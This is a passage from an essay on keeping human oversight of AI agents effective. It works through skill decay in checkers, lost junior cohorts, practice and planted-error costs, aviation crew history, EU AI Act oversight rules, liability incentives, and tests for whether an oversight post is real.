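*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) adds evidence from aviation. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise landing approach by hand. Another found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flying needs. This suggests that office supervisors may lose more of their skill than pilots do, because their work relies almost entirely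 on thinking skills.

Gan and Gan also model how much human skill an organisation would choose to keep. In the model, staff check work with the help of an automated checker that occasionally stops working. Their skill declines without practice or training, both of which cost money. The organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and knows that skill will fade. The table gives the share of errors the organisation catches in the simulation.

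| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Intermediate | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Most informative | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

With the best automated checker, human skill adds so little on a normal day that the organisation deliberately stops routine practice. This choice is beneficial on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. These percentages depend on illustrative values chosen by Gan and Gan, who say that no existing study isolates the mechanism.

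Training people after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation then has to start with 37 percent more capability than it needs, because 1.37 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.

### Where the next supervisors come from

A supervisor who has reconciled accounts for years can practise a skill she once had, but someone who has only ever reviewed an agent's reconciliations has to learn it first. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models why this learning depends on junior jobs. Experts cannot prove that they have passed on their tacit knowledge, so novices cannot simply buy it, and instead exchange their labour for it while working beside an expert. If AI does the junior work, novices have less to offer in return.

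Firms also have a reason to stop hiring juniors before they run short of seniors. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms with a fixed amount of work, where juniors learn by doing tasks and some become senior each year.

Suppose a firm has 100 supervisors and 250 clerks, and a supervisor does twice as much work as a clerk. Each year a tenth of the supervisors and a fifth of the clerks leave. One in twenty of the remaining clerks becomes a supervisor, which replaces the ten supervisors who left. AI then doubles everyone's output. The 100 supervisors can now do almost nine tenths of the work, so the firm needs only 25 clerks, and only one of them becomes a supervisor each year.

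As supervisors leave, the firm starts hiring clerks again. It has 43 a year later, about 111 after ten years and eventually 125, alongside 50 supervisors. The firm ends up half its old size with the same 2.5 clerks per supervisor, but for several years it has almost no entry-level openings. Friebel and colleagues call the people who reach the job market in those years a "lost cohort". After a large enough shock, firms can swing between too few juniors and too many before staffing settles.

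AI permanently changes how many clerks the firm needs per supervisor only if it makes people learn faster. If twice as many clerks became ready to supervise each year, the firm would need half as many per supervisor. Friebel and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up learning. AI helps new workers catch up with experienced ones while they are using it, but students with unrestricted access did worse in exams once they lost it.

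The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI looks like the hiring freeze in this model, though nobody has yet observed the shortage of seniors that should follow. The model assumes that firms will still need seniors, but if AI learns to do senior work before the current seniors retire, firms will never notice the shortage.

### Practice, rotation and their price

Some industries already require practice. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, in the role every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Merely encouraging practice seems less reliable. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, and three years later a government auditor found that the regulator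 was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

The table gives the estimated cost of such measures for an accounts office with 5,000 reconciliations a year and a supervisor who costs $48 an hour. The estimates are based on ten minutes to prepare each planted error and another ten to check it.

| Measure | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in one reconciliation out of 20, before any bonus | 83 | $4,000 |
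| Reconciling by hand for as long as a reactor operator must practise | 224 | $10,800 |
| Rotating the checking among four people who all practise that much | 896 | $43,000 |

Planting errors is the cheapest way to keep a checker attentive, and it also shows how good she is. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help if people miss rare targets partly because they stop expecting them. But it tests only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

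Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. A firm can reduce that risk by telling staff that it plants errors and how often the agent makes real ones. Before a payment goes out, the firm also has to remove any planted errors that nobody caught.

Practice without AI maintains the knowledge a checker needs when an agent fails. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. An accounts office could build a simulator cheaply from old disputes with the outcomes removed. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so she thought training should teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults.

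Rotation limits how long each person spends looking at correct invoices. But the firm has to keep everyone in the rotation skilled, so practice costs more as the rotation grows, even if the number of invoices stays the same.

A firm can also set a minimum level of skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails raises total cost by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, and adds nothing for the other two, which already keep that much skill. A firm can also accept more false alarms during a failure. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent, it catches 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent with the same staff. An accounts office would do this by holding back more payments until the agent works again.

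### When the old skill is no longer worth keeping

Many skills have faded without causing much harm. Few bookkeepers can still add a long column of figures in their heads as fast as their predecessors could, but a firm can easily replace a broken calculator. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if a second automated check still works, if it can safely delay the decision, or if it can get outside help in time. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between plants that can shut down cheaply and automatically, and aircraft, which have to keep flying.

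Most accounts payable work resembles the plant's, because a supplier can usually wait two days for its money. Running every reconciliation through a second AI model would cost about $200 a year at four cents each, as in the earlier example, compared with $10,800 for the supervisor's practice. The second model would cover an outage at the first model's developer, but it would not help much with an error that both models make.

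Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that a low error rate is not enough where mistakes do severe harm, because the number of mistakes also depends on the volume of work. Naito is concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit more material and reviewers may have to work faster to keep up. An accounts office whose company buys the same amount every year does not face this pressure. There is some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. When promotions left patent examiners with less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

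Even where the skill still matters, not every supervisor needs to keep it. A company with 40 accounts offices would spend about $430,000 a year if one supervisor in each office practised as much as a reactor operator must. The same amount of practice for four specialists serving all the offices would cost about $43,000. The specialists could handle disputes and ordinary failures, but not a day when all 40 offices needed them at once.

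## Do law and liability keep a person in the role?

A firm can still have to employ someone to answer for a machine's work after it has lost its economic reason to check that work. European law requires two pilots at the controls of an airliner and a registered auditor's signature on a large company's audit report, and neither rule makes an exception for a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. Similar rules for office work could keep supervisors employed after better AI has made their checks unprofitable. That protection would depend on how easily regulators drop such rules and how much human work the rules require while in force.

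### How the flight engineer's post disappeared

Until the 1980s most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots at a panel of dials. The engineer managed fuel, electrical power, hydraulic pressure and cabin air, watched the engines, and worked through the procedure when something failed. This was skilled but mostly routine supervision, since manuals set out the steps. In new designs such as the Boeing 757 and 767, computers did most of this monitoring and a screen alerted the pilots to faults.

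The computers alone could not remove the post, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a minimum crew for each type of aircraft. In August 1980 it approved the new DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected, and after a deal with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan appointed a task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

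The pilots' and flight engineers' unions argued that two people could be overloaded, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that a third person keeping lookout helped prevent collisions. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with too little to do would get bored and distract the pilots. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) rejected the idea that one side cared only about jobs and the other only about profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

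To settle the question, they compared ten years of accidents on US passenger jets.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Crews of three look worse in the second row and better in the last because their flights were about twice as long. Most accidents happen near airports, so McLucas and colleagues considered rates per departure more meaningful. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mainly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded unanimously that safety did not justify a third crew member.

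The engineers had still been useful. In 37 percent of the near-collisions where a crew of three saw the other aircraft in time, the third person saw it first. Voluntary reports also suggested that crews of two strayed from their assigned altitude more often. But any such benefit was too small to show up in the accident rates, which were based on only 74 crew-related accidents. An accounts supervisor could likewise catch real mistakes without lowering the firm's losses.

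The flight engineer's post disappeared gradually. Crews of two flew only about a quarter of the US airline fleet in 1980, and engineers continued to work on older aircraft until airlines retired the planes. Union pressure also preserved some posts that the regulator did not require. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 but flew the type with crews of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

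### Why Europe still requires the second pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that current rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial passenger jet. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA began studying a change to the rules in 2021.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded for the agency that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". In one simulation, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. The sensors reviewed in the report were less accurate than a colleague. A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot made a mistake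 in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned.

This does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. One simulator experiment found no effect of recent sleep on crew performance, though few pilots took part.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now lists the research as completed and the work on new rules as on hold. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign against the change, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress".

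Regulators can also put a person back in a role. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna business jets. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

The burden of proof largely explains why airlines dropped the flight engineer but still fly with two pilots. By 1981, two-person crews had already made more than 19 million departures, so defenders of the engineer had to show that a third person made flying safer, and they could not. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot during cruise, so the manufacturers have to show that removing the second does no harm. A legal requirement can therefore last a long time, because it prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that might end it. Supervisors in accounts offices have no such protection,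 since a firm can compare an agent's unchecked decisions with the supervisor's on the same invoices before it pays any of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known general rule on human oversight of AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

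- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In most other uses, one trained person could legally oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

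The Act's high-risk list covers software that monitors the accounts supervisor's clerks and evaluates their performance, but not software that reconciles invoices. The law therefore protects human involvement in supervising people more than in supervising a process, and it would do little to keep her checking invoices.

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year through a package known as the digital omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Nobody can yet say how many overseers companies will hire to comply, or what work those people will do.

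### Work that needs a licensed signature

Older professional rules are stricter because they reserve certain acts for licensed people. In many countries, only a licensed professional may prescribe certain drugs, approve the structural design of a large building or sign a company's audit report. In the UK, the senior auditor in charge signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Even if AI tested every entry in the client's ledger instead of a sample, the client would still need that signature.

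A rule that a partner must sign the audit keeps the partner in the role without protecting most of the staff's work. Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours, of which the signing partner works 100 and the staff 1,900. If AI takes over 1,500 of the staff's hours, the partner still signs, but the audit needs only 500 hours of human work. The partner must have enough evidence to support the opinion, but people don't have to gather all of it themselves.

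Licensing can protect some junior work too. EU law requires at least three years of practical training before someone can qualify as a statutory auditor, so a country that wants auditors in ten years needs trainees now. But no individual firm has to provide the training, and each can hope to hire people another firm has trained.

The law usually doesn't reserve any task for an accounts supervisor. She approves payments because her company's rules require it, and the company can change those rules. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and many of these executives ask managers below them to sign internal statements first. If an AI agent's records satisfied the chief financial officer and the auditors, the company could drop the supervisor's statement and keep only the two certifications the law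 requires.

### Paying for a signature instead of a check

Liability can keep a person in a post without giving the firm a reason to let her do it well. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a year about other people, and ten of them are wrong, each causing $20,000 of harm. If nobody reviews the decisions, the firm pays for all of it. If a named person has signed each one, the firm pays only half, and the rest falls on the signer's professional insurance or on victims whose claims fail because a court accepts that the firm took reasonable care. Signing unread takes 15 seconds, while a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 60 percent of errors. At $48 an hour, the yearly costs are:

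| What the person does | Human time | Damages the firm pays | Firm's total cost | Harm done to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Signs unread | $2,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 | $200,000 |
| Checks, then signs | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

The firm does best when a person signs without reading, even though this prevents no harm. If the firm had to pay for all the harm whether or not anyone had signed, the unread signature would save it nothing, and a proper check would cut its total cost from $200,000 to $160,000.

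Liability rules can also give a firm reason to keep a person signing decisions after it no longer pays to have them checked. Under full liability, checking pays only while more than about one decision in 1,500 is wrong. Under the rule that halves the firm's damages, having a person sign without reading is better for the firm than having no signature until errors fall to one in 50,000. At that error rate, the law would be preserving a job with about 42 hours of work a year.

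Real liability rules vary, and the discount is often smaller than this. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence, so having a junior employee sign may shift little of the cost. Putting a person at the end of the process also may not exempt a firm from the rules on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score, even if the lender formally decides whether to lend.

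### Overseers who cannot do what the rules ask

Ben Green made the broadest criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, stressed that officials keep their discretion, or required "meaningful" human input. He found that they depend on abilities people largely lack. The research he reviewed shows that people struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, often deferring to it when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right.

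Green is more worried that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an official to oversee it, and tell the public that a person decides. He proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Green's survey concerned governments, and most of the experiments he drew on used much weaker systems than today's. Later evidence supports him where the machine is clearly better than its checkers, as with the radiologists who saw an AI's estimates and became no more accurate. But in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people improved the result when they received only the cases where the AI had low confidence. Green's demand for evidence would allow that kind of oversight, while a rule that a person must approve everything would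 hinder it.

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares such an overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of the pilots' mistakes drew attention away from the automation, which had left them with little practice and gave them confusing signals.

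A later case fits her argument closely. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

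A checker who takes the blame for errors ought to be paid more for it. If ten errors a year get past her and each has a 1 percent chance of ending a career worth $500,000 to her, she should want an extra $50,000 a year. She will probably get much less if she does not know the error rate or has few other job options. In that case the job survives partly because the firm underpays her for carrying its risk.

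### Reasons to keep an answerable person

The best argument for these posts is that people wronged by an automated decision need a way to contest it, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Someone refused a loan may have facts that the system did not use, and needs to present them to a person with the power to change the decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to such human intervention for many important automated decisions.

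A right to have a person review an automated decision preserves little human work when few people use it. If a firm makes 10,000 decisions a year, people appeal 2 percent of them, and each appeal takes half an hour, the firm needs 100 hours of human time a year. AI could prepare the files, but if it also decided the appeals, people would get a second automated decision instead of a human review.

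Legitimacy is a separate reason to keep a person in the role. People may accept a prison sentence or the loss of custody of a child from a judge appointed through a public process, but refuse to accept it from a more accurate program. This argument is strong where the state uses force, but few suppliers would mind whether a person or a program approved their invoice.

Defenders also say that somebody in the process should face personal penalties. A model cannot go to prison or lose a licence. A company can pay damages, which is enough for many ordinary errors, but the company may itself want the wrong outcome. An auditor who could lose her licence has a reason to refuse when a client wants misleading accounts approved, while an agent that the client configures does not. Personal liability is therefore most useful against pressure from an employer or client, and much less useful against errors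 that a person cannot see.

None of these arguments guarantees good pay or a local job, as Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines shows.

### How to recognise a real post

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions from Sterz and colleagues for an effective overseer. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An auditor or regulator could check for each condition in an accounts office.

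| Condition | Sign of a real post | Sign of a nominal one |
|---|---|---|
| Power | She has stopped payments without suffering for it | Only the software team can stop the agent |
| Knowledge | She sees the contract and the payment history | She sees only the agent's summary |
| Self-control | She checks in short sessions and arrives rested | She approves cases all day without a break |
| Motivation | The firm rewards her for finding errors | The firm rewards her for clearing the queue |

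Time is the easiest aspect of oversight to measure. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a firm allows 15 seconds for a judgment that takes ten minutes, the reviewer is only providing a signature, whatever the job description says.

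A high rate of overrides is, by itself, weak evidence that the supervisor improves results. The firm would have to show that its results get worse when she is absent. It could leave a random half of low-risk decisions unchecked and compare the losses, but errors are rare, so the trial would be slow. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and she catches 60 percent of errors, a trial with 10,000 decisions in each half would leave about ten errors in the unchecked half and four in the checked half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. McLucas and colleagues had the same difficulty with ten years of accidents.

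Planted errors would give an answer sooner, provided an outside auditor placed them. If the supervisor caught almost none, the firm would be paying mainly for her signature. The auditor should also ask her to halt the agent on an ordinary working day and check whether it stops.
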